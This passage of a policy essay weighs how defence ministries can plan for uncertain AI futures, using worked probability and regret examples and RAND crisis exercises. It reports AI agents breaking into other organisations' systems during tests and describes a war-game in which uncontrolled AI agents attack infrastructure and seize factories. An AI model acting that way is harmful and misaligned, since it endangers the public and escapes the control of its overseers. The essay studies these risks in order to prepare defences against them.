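The other gap concerns small groups. In their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. So the gradual view supports the assumptions about large forces, such as the survival of submarines, much better than those about who can build a biological weapon or break into a network. For small groups, Kapoor and Narayanan argue instead that defenders will have AI too and that an attack requires much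 more than information.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

Critics of the discontinuity view often call its scenarios speculative. The word covers several complaints, one of them about probability, and each needs a different answer.

The argument that AI will lead to military dominance has four steps, and war planners might add a fifth, that the leader would use its advantage. If each step has an even chance and none affects the others, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. Readers of a vivid story like *AI 2027* can miss this, because each added detail makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to come true. Kapoor and Narayanan reason similarly about biological attacks. An attacker still needs materials, access to specialised equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each of these harder to obtain.

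But the steps in these scenarios probably do affect one another. If AI turns out to be able to run its own research, then rapid weapons research, a large military lead and a frightened rival all become more likely. To see how much this matters, suppose there are two possible worlds, each with an even chance of being ours. In the fast world every step has a 90 per cent chance, and in the slow world every step has a 10 per cent chance. Each step, taken alone, still has a 50 per cent chance. The chance of all five is now

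0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30,

which is nearly ten times the original figure.

Several routes may also lead to the same harm. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) asks whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capability to more people. Either could ruin a defence plan. If five independent routes each had a 3 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 14 per cent.

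| Assumption | Chance of the harm |
|---|---|
| One route, five independent steps at 50% | 3% |
| One route, steps at 70% in the fast world and 30% in the slow one | 9% |
| One route, steps at 90% in the fast world and 10% in the slow one | 30% |
| Five independent routes at 3% each | 15% |
| Five routes, steps at 90% in the fast world and 10% in the slow one | 49% |

(The last row assumes that the routes affect one another only through which world is the real one.)

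The figure in the last row is almost exactly the chance that the fast world is the real one. A planner who accepts those assumptions in effect faces one big question about AI rather than twenty-five uncertain steps.

Someone who multiplies probabilities can avoid part of this problem by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Delaney did this in his estimate about Chinese sabotage, so his 25 per cent already allows for the links between steps. Critics can easily make the opposite mistake, because almost anything looks improbable if they divide it into enough steps and ignore the links between them.

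Narayanan and Kapoor object more fundamentally that there is nothing to base the numbers on. An insurer can price a car policy from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but AI risk has neither a useful record nor a precise model. If they are right, the 3 per cent figure is no better founded than the 30 per cent one. A critic could still use the arithmetic to show that a sceptic has been careless, but a ministry couldn't use it to decide how worried to be.

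The objection that a scenario is unlikely if it requires many uncertain steps is still reasonable for the full route to a decisive strategic advantage, because that route depends on weapons nobody has built. The objection is weaker for cyber attacks, which need fewer steps. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

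### Forecasts that nothing could refute

A forecaster who predicts superintelligence by 2027 can move the date to 2030 when it doesn't arrive, and then to 2035. If no observation would make the forecaster give up the prediction, a planner has little reason to rely on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say the idea of AGI is so imprecise that we may not know whether anyone has built it, even after the event. Forecasters can ask narrower questions, but then the answers mean less. Their example is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", defined by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave parity a 95 per cent chance by 2040, but that is almost no help to a general who needs to know whether AI could run a supply depot.

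*AI 2027* is less open to this complaint than most forecasts, because it gives dates. Its team later reported that events had moved at about 65 per cent of the pace it predicted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of that team, had published an earlier forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. The gradual view would lead one to expect this pattern, though this is only one forecast.

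The gradual view is also hard to disprove. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a new breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their position, since they predict slow effects however fast the technology advances. They also say that many readers find their thesis almost tautological. But some of their predictions could fail. One, which they chose as a test, is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events. Pruet and colleagues reported in early 2026 that AI could already forecast world events about as accurately as experts. If AI clearly surpasses the experts, that prediction will have been wrong.

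Narayanan and Kapoor define a speculative risk as one that might turn out to be zero, where further research could settle whether it is. This is more useful than the everyday definition. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also class catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, as speculative. AI Futures Project objects to giving such risks a low priority. The asteroid example seems to support that objection, because the sensible response to a 2 per cent chance of impact was to keep tracking the asteroid.

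The objection that nothing could refute the scenarios is now much weaker against *AI 2027*, because events have already shown that its timetable was wrong. The objection still applies to the suggestion that a superintelligence would be like a god, with weapons that nobody could assess.

### Interested parties and false alarms

Many of the people who warn about AI also make money from it. Aschenbrenner started an investment firm that bets on AI. Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* while running a company that sold its services to the Pentagon, and OpenAI published a paper on AI and international security while selling AI to governments.

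Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies use the pretext of an arms race, together with speculative "existential" risks, to discard long-established safety thresholds. These thresholds limit how much risk a system may pose and still be approved for use. Governments and legislatures have not yet agreed on such limits for AI, so the companies have in effect set their own.

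Threat inflation has a long history in defence. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies warned that it might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the estimate to between ten and twenty-five launchers. The United States still built a thousand Minuteman missiles, a purchase that fear of the gap had helped encourage.

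Americans have heard warnings of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" since 1991, and in 2012 the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. No cyber attack has yet done damage on that scale, although hackers have briefly cut off electricity in Ukraine.

Calling AI competition an "arms race" may overstate the threat. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that scholars tend not to regard AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is the better comparison for accidents with civilian AI, since it never had an arms race and suffered a severe public backlash over safety. But Hatz defends the comparison with nuclear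 weapons as a way of thinking, partly because seeing where it fails can be instructive.

A forecaster's financial interest is a reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Alarm can also cost AI companies sales, because it encourages governments to restrict their products. There are also motives for expecting gradual change. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Established arms manufacturers presumably have reasons to hope that the weapons they already make will stay useful.

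Governments have also underestimated threats. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Better observation corrected the mistaken belief in a missile gap, and planners can try to repeat this with AI. The charge of self-interest still holds for AI, since nothing in 2025 or 2026 has removed the conflict of interest. Ministries should therefore want independent tests of AI systems, whatever results they expect.

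### Harm that is happening now

The last complaint is that scenarios about superintelligence distract people from what military AI already does. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that militaries are deploying AI in a growing number of weapons, including drones and uncrewed vessels, and in systems that help soldiers choose targets. Governments wrote the existing rules for simpler machines that followed fixed instructions. It can be very hard to tell why a modern AI system picked one target over another.

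In 2024, during Israel's war in Gaza, the magazine +972 reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants and was known to be wrong in about one case in ten. On those figures, it would have marked about 3,700 people by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

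Khlaaf and West's argument about thresholds is strongest when a government believes it must beat a rival to superintelligence, because it may then field a targeting system before anyone has established how often the system fails. The resulting damage would come from fear of superintelligence, whether or not anyone ever built it.

The remedies for present and future systems arguably overlap, because a ministry that learns to test AI properly and keeps people in charge of it will be better prepared for both. But money and officials' time are limited, and a programme to protect datacentres from missiles does not help a family wrongly placed on a target list.

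A better reply is that present harms were once speculative. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* recalls that the computing pioneer Joseph Weizenbaum feared decades ago that militaries would adopt civilian AI and that it would weaken human judgement and dilute responsibility. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza have confirmed many of his fears, yet there is still no global control on autonomous weapons, so early warning evidently wasn't enough. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* notes that leaders have paid more attention to technologies that do physical damage, and that the treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons came after the bombing of Japan had shown what those weapons could do.

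Recent wars have strengthened this complaint more clearly than any of the others. It is also a problem for the gradual view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous uses of AI to spread slowly because institutions insist on safety first. If Khlaaf and West are right that the defence sector is abandoning its safety thresholds, one of the main constraints on adoption is failing in the sector that Narayanan and Kapoor left out.

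### What the two sides agree on

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, people from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and two of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft.

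Much of the agreement concerns "strong AGI", by which both sides mean AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that AI will broadly behave like a normal technology and spread fairly gradually until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if anyone deployed it within the next decade.

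They all thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side only barely agreed. That side's median dates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen, two to four years later than their medians when they published the scenario. Nobody in the group would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also thought it possible that AI would remain unfit for settings that need very high reliability, which would include many military ones.

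At the same time, they thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. One of the tests they named was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best score had risen from under 1 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September on its standard set-up. Both sides had allowed for this, so a planner can't use it to judge which of them is right. The two sides disagree about how well high scores predict performance in real work, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years.

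Both sides agree that today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, and that nobody should rely on an AI's training as the last line of defence against its misbehaviour. They want governments to employ people who can follow the technology, and AI companies to accept independent audits. They also agree that very rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, although only the *AI 2027* side expects rapid improvement. A defence ministry could follow this advice without deciding which side is right.

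The agreement covers only the next few years, but a typical American weapon programme funded in 2029 would not deliver until about 2041. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think strong AGI will more likely than not exist by then, while Narayanan and Kapoor think no one can usefully foresee the world that far ahead.

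## The case for planning for several futures at once

A ministry that signs a contract in 2029 for a weapon due in 2041 can't wait for forecasters to agree about strong AGI. People who favour hedging think the ministry should decide in advance what would make it change course, rather than guess which forecaster is right.

Governments outside the United States are hearing similar advice. According to *AI National Security Scenarios*, a Canadian workshop found that governments must prepare for the full range of possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) want Europe to have a preparedness plan even though the arrival date of AGI is very uncertain. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and they think it could plausibly emerge between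 2030 and 2040 or even earlier.

### What the hedgers would fund

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) opens by describing how events upset the plans of three American presidents. The attacks of 11 September 2001 ended George W. Bush's attempt to reduce the country's commitments abroad. The Arab uprisings pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ruined Joe Biden's hope of a predictable relationship with Moscow. Policymakers could foresee many of the trends behind these events but mostly had not planned for the most challenging forms those trends could take. Chorev and Predd expect AI to be even more disruptive, and want leaders to be ready to adapt their plans whether they are bullish or bearish about it.

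This kind of preparation mostly takes officials' time. It costs far less than a submarine, but the people who can write a good plan for an AI crisis are probably already busy with China and Russia, and most contingency plans are never needed.

The AGI Rideout strategy is more specific. Frelinger and Mueller would spend money on making the American AI industry resilient and on countering new weapons that rivals develop with AI. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, such as second-strike capability, which made a surprise attack less tempting. Similarly, a rival has less reason to sabotage American datacentres if the industry could recover quickly, and less reason to rush a new weapon into service if the United States could soon counter it.

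This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, in which governments deliberately leave their datacentres exposed. Both strategies borrow from the Cold War, when the superpowers left their cities open to attack and protected their missiles. They differ on whether to treat a datacentre like a city or like a missile. Protecting a datacentre that is about to produce a decisive weapon will alarm the rival, but leaving one exposed needlessly invites an attack if it mostly runs hospitals, banks and army logistics. The same datacentre could do both kinds of work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr also rejects threats of preventive attack, and would rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

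Frelinger and Mueller's strategy gives up two goals that other people consider essential, winning the race to AGI and slowing it down. The United States might therefore follow it faithfully and come second. Some researchers also doubt that racing is as destabilising as Frelinger and Mueller think. In a paper for Perry World House, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could improve strategic stability.

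Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, look beyond the armed forces. They complain that American plans concentrate on AI technology and pay too little attention to its effects on the country. They describe six archetypal strategies, simplified for comparison, and finish with several "no-regret" steps that could serve as the foundations of a fuller strategy. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *RAND's Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a summary written by ChatGPT, lists the six roughly as follows.

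| Strategy | What it would fund | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lead in AI technology | Frontier models, chips, computing power | Dependence on private investors; rivals may copy the results |
| Spread AI through the economy | Adoption in every sector | Disrupted jobs and safety failures, which may slow adoption |
| Run the world's AI networks | American chips, cloud services and datacentres abroad | High costs and a foreign backlash |
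| Make AI safe at home | Safety institutions, licensing, emergency response | Slower innovation; other countries may ignore the rules |
| Share the benefits among Americans | Jobs, health care, education | Inequality and distrust may defeat it |
| Share the benefits with the world | Development, health and climate projects | Limited budgets; China may offer better terms |

Each of the six does best in a particular future and uses money that could have gone to the other five, so none is a hedge. A government that expects AI to overturn the military balance would choose the first, and one that agrees with Horowitz about adoption would choose the second. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman point out that people who prioritise frontier research assume breakthroughs will be hard to copy, while those who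 want to spread American systems abroad often assume they will be easy to copy. Sullivan and Feldman sketch eight possible worlds and, according to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, advise policymakers to choose a base case and then test their policies against more dangerous ones.

### Assumption-based planning

RAND researchers developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when the enemy it had spent forty years preparing to fight was disappearing. Planners who use the method take an existing plan and look for conditions in the world that could make it fail.

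Planners begin by listing a plan's assumptions, including those that nobody wrote down. For example, a hypothetical plan to defend a border with two full-time brigades and two reserve ones has the obvious assumption that the neighbour will need thirty days of visible preparation. Its less obvious assumptions are that satellites will see the preparation, that ministers will believe the analysts who report it, and that the trains will be running when the reservists need them.

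The planners then ask whether the plan would fail without each assumption on the list, and whether some plausible event could make that assumption false while the plan is in force. Losing one railway line would be a nuisance, but losing the thirty days would make the plan fail. AI could plausibly cause the loss of the thirty days in at least two ways. The neighbour might use AI to organise its fuel and transport much faster, or to produce enough false radio traffic and fake images to make an invasion force look like an exercise.

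The planners choose signposts for any assumption that is both essential and vulnerable. A signpost is an observable event, agreed in advance, that shows the assumption is failing and the plan must change. Here, one signpost might be an exercise in which the neighbour moves three brigades to the border in under ten days. Another might be a test in which the ministry's analysts, given a mixture of real and fake images, fail to notice an army assembling.

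A useful signpost distinguishes one future from another. Suppose planners think the thirty-day assumption has a 20 per cent chance of failing, and they pick a signpost that would appear in 80 per cent of the futures where it fails but also in 40 per cent of those where it holds. Seeing the signpost should raise their estimate only to 33 per cent. If the signpost would appear in just 5 per cent of the futures where the assumption holds, seeing it should raise their estimate to 80 per cent. High scores on AI tests are poor signposts because they are also likely in futures where the assumption holds.

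The signpost also has to appear early enough. If it takes four years to turn a reserve brigade into a full-time one, and the signpost is likely to appear only two years before the neighbour can attack at five days' notice, the ministry will be two years late even if it reacts at once.

Planners can take shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for it to fail. To shape, the ministry could buy more sensors or negotiate an agreement under which both countries announce large exercises and admit observers. To hedge, it could build the barracks for a third full-time brigade now and store the brigade's heavy equipment near the border, but wait to recruit until the signpost appears. If the barracks and equipment account for more than two of the four years, the ministry can now respond in time without yet paying for several thousand extra soldiers.

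Assumption-based planning has limits. People can list only the assumptions they think of, and the most dangerous ones may seem too obvious to mention. Planners may also be reluctant to accept that an agreed signpost has been reached. A ministry that has spent ten years building depots for reservists will be tempted to decide that the exercise at the border didn't count, so somebody outside the programme should probably decide whether it did.

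### Robust decision making

Assumption-based planning helps fix weaknesses in a single plan, but ministers often have to choose between several. Robust decision making is designed for that choice. Lempert and others at RAND developed it largely through work on climate and water supply.

The planners first pick some options and decide what would count as failure. They use a computer model to test each option in hundreds or thousands of futures, varying whatever they are unsure about, such as how quickly AI improves, how fast a rival adopts it and how well the new sensors work. Then they search the results for the conditions in which each option fails. A few conditions often account for most of the failures. For example, a plan that relies on submarines might fail only if a rival can detect them and attack within an hour. The planners adjust the options to cope with those conditions and run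 the model again.

The planners use probabilities only at the end, if at all. Because nobody knows how likely an abrupt change is, they ask ministers how likely it would have to be for the ministers to choose differently.

The following invented example has only three options and three futures. In the slow future, AI changes defence over decades. In the fast one, it does so within several years, and in the abrupt one, a rival suddenly gains a large advantage. The numbers combine money spent with damage to the country's security, in arbitrary units, so lower is better.

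| Cost | Slow future | Fast future | Abrupt future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan | 10 | 45 | 90 |
| Crash programme | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Hedge | 20 | 30 | 55 |

The current plan is cheapest in the slow future, and the crash programme is cheapest in the other two. A minister who insists on knowing which future will arrive before choosing a plan would therefore never choose the hedge.

Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that arrives. In the abrupt future, the current plan's result is 90 and the best possible result is 40, so a ministry that kept the current plan has a regret of 90 − 40 = 50. Repeating this subtraction for every entry gives a second table.

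| Regret | Slow future | Fast future | Abrupt future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan | 0 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Crash programme | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Hedge | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

Whatever happens, a ministry that chose the hedge will have done at most 15 worse than it could have. That is by far the smallest worst-case shortfall of any of the options.

Now suppose ministers are willing to use probabilities after all. Let p be the chance of the slow future, and let the other two be equally likely. The expected costs are

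current plan: 10p + 67.5(1 − p)

crash programme: 50p + 30(1 − p)

hedge: 20p + 42.5(1 − p).

The current plan has the lowest expected cost if p is above about 71 per cent, and the crash programme has the lowest if p is below about 29 per cent. Between those values, the hedge has the lowest. If the slow future has a 50 per cent chance, for example, the hedge costs 31.25 on average, compared with 38.75 for the current plan and 40 for the crash programme.

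Much of the disagreement between the three views is about how likely AI is to change defence slowly. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that it will has good reason to keep the current plan, and someone who is 90 per cent sure that the change will be quick has good reason to want a crash programme. Hedging makes sense for people who can't honestly claim that much confidence either way, and most defence ministers should be among them.

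"Assume the worst", the phrase in the title of Chorev and Predd's essay, is a different rule from hedging. A ministry that took it literally would compare the highest cost of each option (90, 50 and 55) and choose the crash programme, which has the lowest. The essay's advice, to be ready to adapt in either case, is much closer to the hedge.

The argument from regret can favour a plan that is hard to justify on expected cost. If the hedge cost 9 more in every future, its largest regret would be 24, still the smallest of the three, so a ministry that looked only at regret would choose it. But as long as the fast and abrupt futures were equally likely, the hedge would not have the lowest expected cost at any value of p.

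Regret also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose an official suggests a much larger crash programme that would cost 80 in the slow future, 5 in the fast one and 10 in the abrupt one. Its largest regret is 70, so the ministry rejects it. But including it in the comparison lowers the minimum cost in the fast and abrupt futures, which raises the hedge's largest regret to 45 while the original crash programme's stays at 40. Adding a rejected option has therefore put the original crash programme ahead of the hedge. So planners shouldn't choose an option only because it has the smallest maximum regret. They should also check it against expected costs and see whether it still ranks first when options are added or removed.

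The example also assumes that the ministry's choice doesn't affect which future occurs. In practice, a crash programme might frighten a rival into starting one of its own. With the slow future at 25 per cent, the crash programme costs 35 on average and the hedge about 37. If the crash programme shifted half of the fast future's probability to the abrupt future, its average cost would rise to nearly 39, making the hedge the better choice. Frelinger and Mueller's case against an all-out race rests on the same kind of effect.

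### The Day After AGI exercises

A computer model can only compare options that somebody has already thought of. To find missing options, RAND puts officials and researchers in an imaginary crisis. It chose crises because the effects of AGI are so uncertain that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, doubt the American government will deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. They think the government is more likely to react to particular incidents, which it can at least prepare for.

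Each exercise lasts two hours and has ten to sixteen players, who need no preparation. They play senior members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis takes place twelve to eighteen months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. In the first turn, the players hear about the crisis, question an expert and discuss what the president should do. In the second turn, the crisis worsens or changes direction, and they must reconsider. Note-takers record which questions the decisions depended on, and which capabilities and plans the players wished they had.

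RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in the spring of 2025. It begins with a huge cyber attack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories, and their goals are unknown. The premise seemed less far-fetched after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents than it had in early 2025.

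In all four runs, the players' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off any Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a terrorist group, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess would have been very damaging. The players asked for a much faster way to trace attacks that involve AI, including a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

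They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, which applies the idea of hedging to a single week. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating datacentres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. The players called these responses "no-regret", but most measures given that name would be better described as "low-regret". If an isolated datacentre turns out to be clean, for example, the hospitals and banks that lost its services will regret the decision.

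Players in every run also thought that the attack in the second turn might have damaged infrastructure beyond easy repair, and they wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. In one run, players noticed that they were planning to coordinate with companies and allies over networks that the AI had probably already taken over. The rest of the plan would not work without a separate, trusted means of communication.

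The most useful finding is probably how many plans were missing. The players wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but they didn't know which ones were most vulnerable or whether the government could switch them off. Many would belong to private companies, and some would have come from abroad. The players had no ranking of which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In two runs, some players wanted to ask citizens to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that people would smash equipment the country needed to recover.

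*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario about a race in which American intelligence agencies report that China's Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

The players had to judge whether either claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's, while those who worried most about safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first also thought there was less time, and they recommended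 aggressive steps that would have bypassed normal government procedures. The players' estimates of how much time was left depended partly on how they defined AGI, which is worrying if such estimates inform a decision about war.

None of this shows how likely either crisis is. RAND wrote the scenarios, and Smith and colleagues say they deliberately emphasised loss of control because the possible harm is so large. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, players are simply told that a rogue AI is responsible, so the game isn't evidence that an AI could or would do such a thing. The centre that runs the exercises also takes gifts from philanthropists who are worried about AI, though RAND says donors don't influence its findings.

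The players also differed from a typical cabinet. Current or former officials filled seventeen of the fifty places across the four runs of Robot Insurgency, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. The organisers chose many players because they already worked on AI or were interested in it, so these players may have been more willing than most officials to take the premise seriously. The organisers also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs.

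The largest gap is that players asked for seven main capabilities and five sets of plans without having to pay for them or choose among them. The exercises also didn't test whether any of these would have helped. Smith and colleagues intend to run the scenario again with some of the capabilities in place, which would be a better test. Girven adds that RAND will eventually combine the findings from different scenarios, so a measure that players request in many unrelated crises may be a good candidate for a hedge. But because all the players were on the American side, the exercises can't show how Chinese leaders would respond to a call about a rogue AI, or whether they would believe it.

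### Is hedging worth the money?

An unsigned blog critique of Rideout, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), doubts the strategy's claim to be "relatively low-cost". According to the critique, the strategy includes stronger and more dispersed infrastructure, countermeasures, and two new organisations, one to respond to hostile uses of AI and one to gather intelligence on them. The critique argues that all this would be very expensive and would take engineers away from improving AI, and that new defence bureaucracies have often slowed decisions.

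Hedging costs money. In the invented example, the hedge costs 10 more than the current plan if the slow future arrives, and a ministry should think of that extra cost as an insurance premium. Whether the premium is reasonable depends on its size, so supporters of hedging should publish an estimate before they call it low.

Some of the money might be useful even in the slow future. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects frequent accidents as companies and governments connect AI agents to already complicated systems. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that failures in complex, tightly connected systems can combine in ways no designer could foresee. If so, the harm from accidents would reduce what a country gains from AI, and a careful country could eventually overtake one that started earlier.

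To use invented numbers, suppose the leading country gains 10 a year from AI and loses 4 to accidents. Its rival starts two years later and also gains 10, but loses only 2 to accidents and precautions together. The leader is 12 ahead when the rival starts, but the gap shrinks by 2 a year and closes after six years. The argument holds only if the leader's head start doesn't keep growing, and it applies much better to backup power and secure communications than to a weapon built to counter one that may never exist.

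A more serious objection is that the hedge might fail in the future it is meant for. *Analytical Evaluation Report* raises the possibility that AI will improve itself so quickly that getting through the transition would only postpone a country's irrelevance. In the example, the hedge leads to a loss of 55 in the abrupt future. If that loss were above 80, the hedge's largest regret would be above 40, and the crash programme would be the better choice even by the hedgers' own rule. So hedging makes sense only if some measures short of a crash programme, such as submarines that a rival can't find, would still protect a country after the rival has pulled far ahead. If AI could find and destroy all the submarines, there might be no worthwhile hedge.

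### Is it too vague?

Advice to be ready to adapt deserves some suspicion because nobody could object to it. A ministry can announce that it is preparing for a full range of AI futures and then buy what it would have bought anyway.

A ministry can avoid vague hedging by making its plans specific enough that an audit could find it had failed to follow them. For each vulnerable assumption, it would name the signpost, the official who watches for it, the action that follows and the money set aside for that action. "We will monitor AI's effect on warning time" commits nobody to anything. A specific commitment would be "If our analysts miss two of the next five simulated invasions, we will begin recruiting a third full-time brigade within ninety days." Ministries seldom write such commitments because they can embarrass a minister.

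*Analytical Evaluation Report* finds a related weakness in Rideout. By its account, Frelinger and Mueller doubt that a country could reliably tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet they would set up an intelligence centre to spot dangerous military uses of AI in time. Both positions can be reasonable because the tasks are different. There is no agreement on what AGI would look like, but a navy can describe the signs that a rival keeps finding its submarines. The warning might still come late, since a rival could test its detection software in secret and reveal it only in a war.

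### Does it only put off the choice?

Hedging deliberately postpones some choices. Waiting is valuable if a ministry will know more later and can still act on what it learns. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* makes an optimistic version of this argument. If advanced AI lets governments carry out new plans very quickly, they could keep their current policies for now and make a large change of direction shortly before a crisis, as long as they had worked out the ideas and plans beforehand.

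Planning for several futures is demanding for governments. The players in Two Moonshots who wanted to move fast thought they would have to bypass the usual procedures, and those in Robot Insurgency found that the plans they needed didn't exist. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports that its researchers found the same lesson across their work on the subject, which is that the tools for a crisis have to be ready long before it arrives. A government that waits without doing this preparation is still following its current plan, even if it calls the waiting a hedge.

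Some choices can't wait. A new submarine takes well over a decade to design and build, so a navy that wants extra boats in the early 2040s has to order them at about the same time as it would have without AI. It can choose the software much later, and it can leave space and spare electrical power in the hull for equipment not yet invented. The extra space costs money from the start, and the navy will have spent that money on the wrong ship if AI makes submarines easy to find.

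## Whether AI will change faster than defence plans can

A navy that orders a submarine before it knows what AI will do to submarines is relying on having time to correct a mistake. It will have enough time only if

W > r + d + b

where W is the time between the first warning of a new capability and the moment it takes effect, r is the time the ministry needs to recognise the warning, d is the time it needs to decide what to do, and b is the time it needs to build and field the response.

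Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival would ordinarily need twelve years to research a new sensor and eight to build and test it, and that its scientists publish a first result at the start. The defender then has twenty years of warning. It needs one year to recognise the warning, two to decide on a response and twelve to build it, which leaves five years to spare. If AI makes the rival's research ten times faster but does not speed up building and testing, the warning shrinks to 9.2 years and the response arrives almost six years late. If AI also halved the defender's building time, the response would take nine years and arrive just in time. The outcome depends on which parts of each side's work AI speeds up, so it cannot be predicted from a single measure of AI progress.

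### How long a response takes

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 43 of the most expensive American weapon programmes have delivered a first usable version, after an average of eleven years. Another 17 have a future delivery date and are expected to take more than twelve years. The Pentagon also has a faster route, meant to finish within five years. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with technology that wasn't ready, and GAO found that some programmes ended without producing anything the forces could use.

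Some defence planners have to look decades ahead, as with the Columbia class of submarines, which will carry American nuclear missiles. Officials ordered the first study of the options in 2008, formally started the programme in 2017 and authorised construction in 2020, according to the Department of the Navy's *Columbia Class Submarine (SSBN 826) December 2021 Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2022). GAO reports that the first boat is at least eighteen months behind its contracted delivery date, though the navy still plans to have it operational in October 2030. The navy intends to buy the last of the twelve boats in fiscal year 2035, according to the Naval Submarine League's *Report to Congress on Navy’s Columbia-class Submarine Program 2 October 2025* (2025), and wants the class to remain survivable through 2084.

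The officials of 2008 were therefore making assumptions about the ocean in 2084, 76 years ahead. In 1932, 76 years before 2008, no country had radar in service and nobody had discovered nuclear fission.

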